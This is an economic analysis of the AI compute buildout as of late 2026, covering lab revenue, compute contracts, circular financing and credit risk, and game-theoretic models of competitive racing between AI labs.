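The calculation also uses spending as a measure of compute. If a dollar spent on serving users bought 20% more compute than a dollar spent on research, a research share of 67% by cost would be 63% by compute. The calculation also counts the labs' internal use as research. If a tenth of their compute went to ordinary office work and programming, the original answer of one third would fall to 28%. Finally, it assumes that all these chips are equally busy, although Epoch AI estimates only how many chips a lab has available. The figures therefore can't show whether some chips sit idle, as people who see a speculative boom would expect.

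Correcting other omissions would raise the answer. Microsoft, Amazon and the leading Chinese developers also do frontier research, and if a tenth of the compute outside the five labs went to such work, it would add five or six percentage points. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add up to 25% to OpenAI's compute, depending on how one counts it. Including this compute wouldn't change the answer, because all of it serves users. It would raise the labs' share of the world's compute and lower the share of their compute that goes to research by amounts that cancel out.

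About a quarter is therefore a better estimate than a third, and final training runs would take only 2% to 6% of the world's AI compute. Building the next frontier models is a major use of the buildout, but most AI chips were being used for other things at the end of 2025. The race explanation fits the labs much better than it fits the buildout as a whole.

### Whether the balance is moving towards inference

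Many investors expect inference to become the main use of compute as more people use AI. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* argues that demand for inference is growing faster than the costs of training and research. Even so, the share of compute used for inference can fall, as Anthropic's accounts suggest. The company sold much more, but each sale needed less compute, and most of the new capacity went to research. At OpenAI, the share used to serve users rose from about a quarter in 2024 to half in 2025. The two leading labs are moving in opposite directions, so there is no clear trend yet.

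Chips are changing in favour of inference. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than peak computing power, using an index of how many requests a chip can handle at once. The index assumes that an agent has already stored 262,000 tokens of material and that each request adds about 1,000 more, so memory matters as much as raw speed. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 chip is worth eight of the older H200s, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, should bring a smaller gain of about 2.2 times over the GB300.

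This growth is in the hardware's potential output. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

Some inference also goes into building new models rather than serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, and so is writing artificial training data. A lab could therefore fill a data centre with chips designed for inference and use all of them for research.

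The labs' share of the world's compute is changing faster than the share of their own compute that they use for research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI calculated that if the two labs started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

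Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects two AI labs to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He thinks they will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. The labs have less than half of the old chips, so half of the new ones wouldn't give them a majority. For his forecast to hold, their share of new capacity must keep rising in 2028.

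Frontier research could therefore take a larger share of the world's compute even if every lab devoted more of its own compute to serving customers. If the labs' share of the world's compute rose from 38% to 60%, while the fraction they used for research fell from two thirds to half, frontier research would grow from 25% to 30% of the world's total.

### What customers use the models for

Some of the compute that serves customers also helps to build AI, because the largest known use is writing software. Businesses using Claude for software and office work account for much of Anthropic's growth, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A November 2026 Economist article, relayed in Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, reported that coding agents had become the main source of revenue in the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI. One Anthropic investor told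 the magazine that the largest customers provide a disproportionate share of sales and that their heaviest users are nearly always software engineers.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides a rough lower limit for software's share. It was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to *meet the father of claude* on the investment site inter.capital. That is about an eighth of Anthropic's total revenue, which was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, or $19 billion a year. Software's true share is higher because programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools.

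Only some software work advances AI. An engineer who uses Claude to repair a bank's payment system has no effect on the next model, but an engineer at a chip designer might. Some companies spread AI by building it into their products. Vercel, which helps developers make websites, uses Claude internally and offers it to its customers, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. In July 2026, the number of tokens passing through Vercel rose by 59% and spending on them rose by 37%, while the average price per token fell by 13.6%.

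If the five labs have 38% of the world's AI compute and keep two thirds of it for research, about 25% of the world total goes to frontier research and about 13% to the labs' paying customers and free users. Suppose half of that 13% is used for software, and half of the software work helps to build or spread AI. That work would use about 3% of the world's compute, a small addition to the 25% for research. It could still have a disproportionate effect, since a few hours of an agent's work might produce code that makes thousands of chips more efficient.

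Some customers use a model's answers to train models of their own, a practice called distillation. When another developer pays for those answers, the compute counts as serving a customer, even though its purpose is to build a new model. Denain and Wu noted that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Anthropic has been trying to limit the practice. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reported that the amended prospectus gave no further detail on how much revenue distillation brings in.

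## Whether investment follows demand or runs ahead of it

Companies have to order AI capacity long before they know who will use it, so they risk having too few paying customers when the bills arrive. Anthropic usually books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It must therefore have ordered most of what it used in the third quarter of 2026 between January and September 2025. It earned $2.5 billion in those nine months, compared with $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

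### Cloud sales and the labs' revenue

Customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. ServerNews, citing the research firm Synergy, reported that growth had sped up for 12 quarters in a row. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, grew 39%. Google Cloud doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion, partly by selling chips, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

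AWS doesn't seem to be using low prices to achieve this growth. Amazon reported that AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, or from about 35% of revenue to 39%. These margins overstate how profitable a fast-growing cloud business is, because depreciation on a data centre starts only when it opens. The money already spent on sites under construction hasn't yet reduced profit.

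Anthropic's sales are the clearest sign of demand outside the cloud companies. The table uses figures from the company's share prospectus, as given in *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The compute costs for the first two quarters are calculated from the half-year total and the second quarter's ratio.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
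| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its revenue comes from a fairly wide group of customers. Over 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, and the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue, which the company may lose as it enforces those rules.

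### Chip rents and token prices

AI chip rents have risen, whereas they should be falling if companies had built too many data centres. Renting an Nvidia H100 cost just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 and nearly $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reported that Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 in October.

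Even the six-year-old A100 chip costs more to rent than it did in January. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every chip model were 9% to 143% higher than they would be if the chip lost its value evenly over six years, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The firm invests in AI and would benefit from good news about it, but it used rental data from another company, Ornn. Ornn's figures show the rent for the newer B200 up 120% since January, but Silicon Data's show it up less than 25% by August.

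High rents are good evidence of a shortage, but they don't show who is paying. Anthropic's short-notice rentals in the third quarter probably pushed rents up for everyone else. Other labs pay their rent with investors' money. Higher memory prices also make new servers more expensive, which raises the value of old ones even if demand stays the same.

Although chip rents have gone up, the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Use would have to grow about 34-fold to keep revenue level. Rents can keep rising while that price falls if chips and models become more efficient and people respond by using far more AI. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it in total.

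It depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose use Q changes with price P in proportion to P^(−e), where e is the elasticity of demand. Revenue R is price times use:

R = P × Q, so R is proportional to P^(1−e)

If the price elasticity of demand (e) is 1.5, halving the price raises use 2.8-fold and revenue 1.4-fold. If e is 0.7, use still rises 1.6-fold, but revenue falls by about a fifth. When prices fall because each token needs less computing, the total compute required changes in the same proportion as revenue. More data centres are then justified only if e is above one or demand is growing for other reasons.

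Amazon said the number of tokens passing through its Bedrock service grew nearly 17-fold in a year. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026) reported that Alphabet's paid access to its models grew more than fourfold by the same measure. These figures are consistent with demand that responds strongly to price, but much of the growth would probably have happened even at constant prices, because the models improved and people found new uses for them. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without the cuts, the same use would have produced revenue growth of 52% instead of 47%.

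Cheaper models can be widely used without receiving most of the spending. More than half of the text passing through Vercel went to freely downloadable models in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of what Vercel's customers spent.

### Slower sales and scarcer cash

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI calculates the figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use. People familiar with the company mostly blamed its new model, GPT-6.2, which was received less well than GPT-6 was in September.

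Two flat months don't show that demand for AI has stopped growing. OpenAI cut some prices fivefold in July, so its customers could be using more for the same money, and Anthropic's sales were still rising in October. But OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Chivers (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* that the company had also missed revenue targets in the spring, when its commitments stood at $600 billion. Investors have responded to the shortfall, and OpenAI has reduced the funding round it was seeking from at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

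Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses generated. Fitzgerald calculates that the three companies and Microsoft together had $62 billion of free cash flow over the latest 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The total fell by $88 billion in three months, and another fall of that size would make it negative.

Alphabet's position is a little better than its $9.1 billion cash flow shortfall suggests, because that figure included a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine and chips bought to sell to customers. Meta's spending is further ahead of its sales. Meta says its AI model Muse is expensive to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year. It says Muse will become profitable once that happens and revenue is "at scale". Unlike Amazon, Meta doesn't have a large cloud business with customers already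 waiting for the capacity.

The hyperscalers have filled the gap mainly with debt. By early December 2026, they had sold $279 billion of bonds that year, more than 2.5 times their total for 2025. That already exceeded Goldman Sachs's full-year forecast of $250 billion, and the bank expected $400 billion in 2027, according to The Corner's *Tech giants' CDSs trigger warnings over AI debt* (2026).

Lenders have started to charge more, and the increase is much larger for some borrowers than for others. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* measured how far credit spreads widened over three months. A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe benchmark such as government debt. The table's last column converts each increase into extra yearly interest on $10 billion of new borrowing.

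| Borrower | Median rise in spread | Extra interest a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 percentage points | $15 million |
| Chip makers | 0.30 points | $30 million |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 points | $118 million |
| Oracle | 1.78 points | $178 million |
| CoreWeave | 5.57 points | $557 million |

An extra $15 million is trivial to Amazon, but CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and loses money, would have to pay about 17.5% a year on new unsecured debt. Borrowing costs for data-centre companies also depend on their tenants. Spreads rose by 0.61 percentage points for a company that leases to Amazon and by 2.90 for one that leases to CoreWeave. Lenders seem to doubt that the weaker companies will survive until the revenue arrives, which is a narrower worry than doubting that people want AI.

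### How money goes round in a circle

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show how circular financing works. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic later promised to spend at least $110 billion with AWS over ten years. AWS counts that promise in its backlog (the value of contracts it has yet to fulfil), which Amazon uses to justify building more data centres. Anthropic pays rent as it uses them, which AWS records as revenue.

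Amazon also records a gain when other investors raise Anthropic's valuation, because accounting rules require it to update the value of its stake. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that, mainly for this reason, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of about $53.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It valued its stake at about $190 billion. The gain raised Amazon's reported profit but brought in no cash. Alphabet, by contrast, lost $8.7 billion on its investments in the third quarter, partly because its stake in SpaceX fell in value.

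Suppose a cloud company invests $100 in a lab, and the lab spends all of it renting the company's chips. The company has its $100 back and reports $100 of revenue. If the electricity and wear on the chips cost $60, it also reports a $40 profit. In effect, the company has exchanged computing that cost it $60 to provide for shares in the lab. That may be a bargain if the lab succeeds, but if the lab fails, the company has given the computing away and the $40 profit it reported was not a real gain.

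Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic is only about 7% of what Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's accounts also include an option to invest up to $5 billion more and a credit line that opens as Amazon delivers computing power. Investing the full $5 billion would raise the share to 12%. Amazon helped start this circular financing, but Anthropic has to get most of the money elsewhere, and so far its customers have provided it. They paid $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while Anthropic's compute cost $18.8 billion.

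Broadcom has taken a larger risk by leasing Google's AI chips to Anthropic for about $161 billion. To help pay for the chips, Broadcom has arranged a $63 billion funding package, according to Business Standard's *Credit swaps for tech companies reach records amid supply concerns*. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom could lose both a customer and the money spent on the chips.

### Two customers and almost half the backlog

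Jefferies estimated how much the hyperscalers depended on OpenAI and Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 (Business Today, 2026).

| Company | Labs' share of cloud revenue | Labs' share of backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 6% | 45–50% |
| Google | about 45% | about 40% |
| Microsoft | about 25% | 30–40% |

The combined backlog of the major hyperscalers was $2.34 trillion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Amazon's two figures differ so much because the labs have signed very large contracts but have only begun to use them. Jefferies expected the labs' share of AWS revenue to reach 12% to 18% in the third quarter, or $5.5 billion to $8.3 billion. AWS revenue grew by $13 billion over the year, so the labs would account for 42% to 64% of the growth if they had spent nothing there before, and less if they had. The broker Hargreaves Lansdown took a different view in *Amazon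 (Q3 Results)*, writing that the latest growth in Amazon's backlog came from a wide mix of customers.

A cloud provider's revenue from an AI lab can be as sound as its revenue from a bank. If a law firm pays Anthropic to review contracts and Anthropic uses the money to rent chips from Google, the money comes from a customer outside the AI industry who wanted the service. Google's revenue is less secure if the lab pays from its latest funding round, or if the lab's customer is another start-up that relies on investors' money. Accounts rarely show how much of a lab's income comes from such start-ups.

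A backlog is weaker evidence of demand than revenue because it includes years of computing that nobody has used yet. Published figures can also be much larger than the amount a customer is firmly committed to buy. In the spring, The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* relayed a report of a $200 billion contract, which was more than 40% of Google's backlog at the time. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists a minimum of $121.3 billion for Google, with other planned purchases subject to conditions.

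The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI is less profitable than expected: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and suppliers would not receive the revenue that labs had promised them. The same few companies would suffer all three losses, because they are one another's shareholders, lenders and customers.

### How long contracts create pressure

When Anthropic amended its prospectus in November, it had about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, while its own customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future work. About 79% of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and most of them could use less next month. Anthropic's suppliers are much better protected. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) cited a report that Anthropic owed about 80% of an earlier total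 of $518 billion in commitments whether or not anyone used the capacity.

The hyperscalers have also made long-term commitments. Alphabet has promised to pay its suppliers $924 billion for equipment, energy and other purchases, while its cloud customers have promised to pay it $561 billion.

A lab that pays a fixed bill for computing has more reason to cut prices when some of its capacity is unused. Suppose a lab rents $100 million of computing a month, and customers use 70% of it and pay $140 million, leaving the lab $40 million. If a 20% price cut filled the remaining capacity, revenue would rise to $160 million and the lab would have $60 million left. If the lab paid only for the computing it used, the same cut would reduce what it had left from $70 million to $60 million.

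Delaying a new model can also be expensive, because a lab's sales may slow while its rent stays the same. Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. GPT-5 shows how little time a lab can have to recover its research spending. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model and spent $4 billion running its services. That left $2 billion, well short of the $5 billion it had spent on research in the four months before the release. They add that research for one model also helps with the next, so the loss on GPT-5 alone exaggerates the problem.

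Anthropic's price cuts are poor evidence of this pressure, because it cut the price of its Opus model in September while still short of capacity. Greater efficiency and cheaper rivals explain the cuts better. OpenAI's behaviour fits the argument better. With its sales flat, it planned to show advertisements in ChatGPT more widely and to launch models for new markets such as cybersecurity. But a company with disappointing sales might do the same without any contracts. A lab can also use spare chips for research, though that doesn't cover the rent on them.

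### What Anthropic's contracts require

Tom's Hardware estimated the yearly cost of the five contracts with the largest stated amounts in Anthropic's first prospectus. It spread the cost of four evenly over their terms and counted the fifth, with SpaceX, at its full monthly rate.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $3.1 billion a month | into 2029 | $37 billion |
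| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | 5 years | $32 billion |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | about 7 years | $16 billion |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 10 years | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | about 6½ years | $7 billion |
| Together | | | $103 billion |

The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reported that, according to the amended prospectus, Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, which averages $105 billion a year.

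In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute. If that ratio stayed the same, the five contracts would go with yearly revenue of:

$103 billion × 1.72 = $177 billion

That is about $44 billion a quarter, compared with the $17 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter. If its revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would pass $44 billion in the second quarter of 2027. At 20% a quarter, it would take until the first quarter of 2028. Anthropic forecasts $190 billion to $200 billion for all of 2028, according to Observer.

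Anthropic could survive on less than the $177 billion. In the third quarter it made a small operating loss, and compute was a little over half of its operating costs. It could break even on $134 billion if its non-compute costs stayed at about $31 billion a year, but some of those costs, such as fees to companies that resell Claude, would grow with sales. Anthropic could also sell some of the computing capacity it now uses for research, if it found buyers.

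Anthropic can also cancel the largest of the five contracts, with SpaceX, on 90 days' notice after March 2027. That would reduce the yearly cost to about $66 billion and the matching revenue to $113 billion, and SpaceX would suddenly need another customer for the capacity. Anthropic can't leave its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon or Microsoft this way unless they fail to deliver or break the agreement.

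The bills will arrive gradually, with about $70 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic could pay all of that without earning anything, since it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it raised $81 billion by selling shares in November. The danger is that sales slow later, after the larger contracts have started.

### Who pays for the next round

Amazon's operations generated $168 billion in cash over the 12 months to September, $42 billion less than its capital spending, so the company covered about 80% of that spending itself. Alphabet covered 82% of its capital spending in the third quarter. Customers still fund most of the hyperscalers' building, but much of that money comes from advertisers and grocery shoppers rather than buyers of AI services.

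In the third quarter, AWS's operating profit was about a third of the $51 billion it spent on new assets. Operating profit understates the cash AWS generates, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash. Still, at this rate of growth, AWS depends on Amazon's lenders and other businesses to fund its expansion up front.

Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reported an analyst's projection that the four largest hyperscalers would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate, so outside money would pay for about a third of the buildout. The spending figure looks low, because the companies' plans for 2026 and the consensus forecast for 2027 already add up to almost that much. If they spend more without earning more, outside money will pay for a larger share.

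If investors refused to lend, some companies would have to stop building much sooner than others. Alphabet needed $9.1 billion from outside in the third quarter but raised $41 billion by selling bonds and shares, and it ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and securities. Even if its shortfall grew fivefold, those reserves would last nearly a year and a half. OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet but loses far more money than Anthropic. CoreWeave expects its next loan to cover more than 90% of the cost of the equipment it is buying.

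Tighter credit has already changed some plans. Oracle said in October that it would raise only another $20 billion over the next several years, and the price of insurance against its default fell by the most in nearly nine months. CoreWeave plans to avoid more unsecured borrowing at current rates through 2027 and to borrow against its chips instead, at 7% to 7.5%. Amazon and Alphabet still plan higher spending for 2027. So far, tighter credit has restrained the weaker builders but barely affected the largest ones. This gives some support to Christopher Wood's warning about credit, but not yet to his forecast of a peak.

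The damage could still spread upwards. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that some of its future capacity depends on partners raising the money to buy chips. If they failed, Anthropic would have less to sell, its revenue would grow more slowly, and lenders would have another reason to worry about the companies that depend on Anthropic. If lenders then lent less, the buildout would shrink through the same feedback between revenue and lending that helped it grow.

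### When investors lose and the data centres stay open

A data centre can be a bad investment for the people who built it and a good one for the next owner. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, using $2 billion from shareholders and $8 billion of debt. It runs out of cash, and another company buys the site for $5 billion. The shareholders lose everything and the lenders recover 62.5 cents on the dollar. To earn 10% a year on what it spent, the first owner had to make $1 billion a year after running costs. The new owner needs only $500 million, so it can charge lower rents and still earn the same return.

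Some investors are already losing money even though the equipment is in demand. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar in October, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, although rents for chips like the ones it owns were rising that year. Its lenders doubted that it could pay the interest on nearly $50 billion of debt.

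How much a new owner would gain depends on how long the chips last. In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the cloud companies of assuming overly long lives for their equipment, which makes yearly costs look smaller. The rising rent on six-year-old A100s is evidence against his claim for now. But those rents are rising because of a shortage, and a crash would put many newer chips on the market at once. Older chips, which use more electricity for the same work, might then earn less than they cost to run.

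In a financial crash, hyperscalers would order fewer chips, and labs that relied on new funding might have to stop training larger models. But companies that only wanted to use existing models could find them cheaper for a few years.

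## Whether competition makes companies move faster than they would choose

Suppose two companies are each about to release an AI model. Each can wait until its safety work is finished, or rush. If both wait, each earns 10. If only one rushes, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. If both rush, each earns 7. The table shows what the first company earns.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
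| Company waits | 10 | 4 |
| Company rushes | 12 | 7 |

Each company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, rushing earns 12 instead of 10, and if the rival rushes, rushing earns 7 instead of 4. Both therefore rush and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both waited. A promise to wait doesn't help, because each company still gains 2 by breaking it if the other keeps it. Axios compared the labs' position to this situation, which is called the prisoner's dilemma.

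Now suppose that a company that rushes alone earns only 9, perhaps because customers distrust a model with little testing behind it. If the rival waits, the company does better by waiting too, since 10 is more than 9. If the rival rushes, it still does better by rushing. Both waiting is now stable, but so is both rushing, and the result depends on trust. Let p be the chance that the rival waits. On average, the company earns:

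waiting: 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

rushing: 9p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 2p

Waiting is better only if p is above 75%. Companies in this position can rush even though neither would gain by rushing while the other waits. Good information about the rival might be enough to stop them, whereas companies in the first game need a penalty that makes rushing alone less profitable.

### More rivals and more information

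*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures how much they mind losing to a rival. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

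If no team knows how skilled anyone is, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = µ/(en)

If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When µ is 2 and e is 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and have a 60% chance of disaster. If the five teams minded losing half as much, the risk would fall to 20%.

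Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

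These results depend on a race with a single winner and a single decision, in which less safety always means more speed. That description does not fit a lab whose careful testing wins it business customers, or one that can come second and still make money.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the speed of AI development in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the model, three labs progress from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A higher share gets the lab to the second point sooner, but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which would ruin all three labs if it happened at any of them.

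Gan calculated how much safer one more month of delay would have to make things before a lab accepted it. For a racing lab, the reduction in cumulative hazard has to be at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is their monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ is how strongly arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the total is about 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the chance to win value that would otherwise go to rivals. Under a single rule for all three labs that took the whole danger into account and left the odds of winning unchanged, the threshold for accepting a month's delay would be 0.25%.

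| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

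Most of this excess speed comes from the prize partly because of how Gan set up the model. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs use half their compute for capability research. He then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The calculation therefore can't show that real labs are racing, but it does show that if the danger is this high, impatience and shared risk are far too weak to explain why labs would use so much compute for capability research.

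The effect of the prize for speed also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after making each lab count all the danger it creates closes only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose to spend half their compute on research.

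The model also assumes that labs earn no money from customers along the way, so they can cut research to almost nothing without worrying about this year's sales. And it assumes that safety research makes steady progress over time. Without that progress, slowing down would only mean living longer with dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

Safety requirements alone do little to slow Gan's race. If every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%, but labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. For the same reason, he expects the White House Accord, which covers controls and audits, to leave the speed of development unchanged. Labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published every finding immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and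 leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

### Whether companies can hold each other back

Labs might also restrain themselves without a common rule. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

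When that risk is low, the firms always race. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would rather hold back than lose everything. At risk levels in between, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the second version of the two-company game.

The condition for the two firms to be better off pacing together than racing together is:

hazard from racing > (1 − g)(α − β)

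g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is how fast they shrink with its rival's. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and that safety moves at half their top speed. Pacing would lower yearly profit growth by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if racing carries a hazard of more than about 5% a year. This threshold is a minimum because each firm must also resist going ahead alone.

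In the strategy Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and the leader decides when to pause. So a trailing firm that releases models quickly while the leader waits isn't necessarily breaking an understanding between them.

Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide their progress. If a rival would notice a broken promise within a week, a cheater gains a week's lead before the rival speeds up too. If the cheater keeps new capabilities internal for six months before release, it can gain six months. Armstrong and colleagues found earlier that information adds to the danger. The results differ because teams in their model decide once and can't react afterwards, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish cheating. Publishing who is ahead may therefore increase the pressure on labs in general and still be necessary for an agreement.

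Rivalry makes labs reluctant to provide that information. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of its development. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that labs have given outside evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

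### Release dates and testing time

Microsoft's new Bing, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard all appeared within four months of ChatGPT, as Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* recounted in 2023. Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft presented Bing. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models within minutes of each other.

Some of these coincidences would happen even if labs ignored each other. If two labs each release models at random times, once every 60 days on average, about one in five of a third lab's releases will fall within a week after one of theirs. Labs also get new chips and learn of new techniques at about the same time, which brings their releases closer together.

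A change of plan in response to a rival is better evidence of competitive pressure. According to press reports of a memo, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, and told staff to postpone work on advertising and other products so they could focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month. The memo shows that a rival's model changed what OpenAI worked on. It's harder to know whether OpenAI gave up safety work or anything else it would have chosen to do if it had no competitors.

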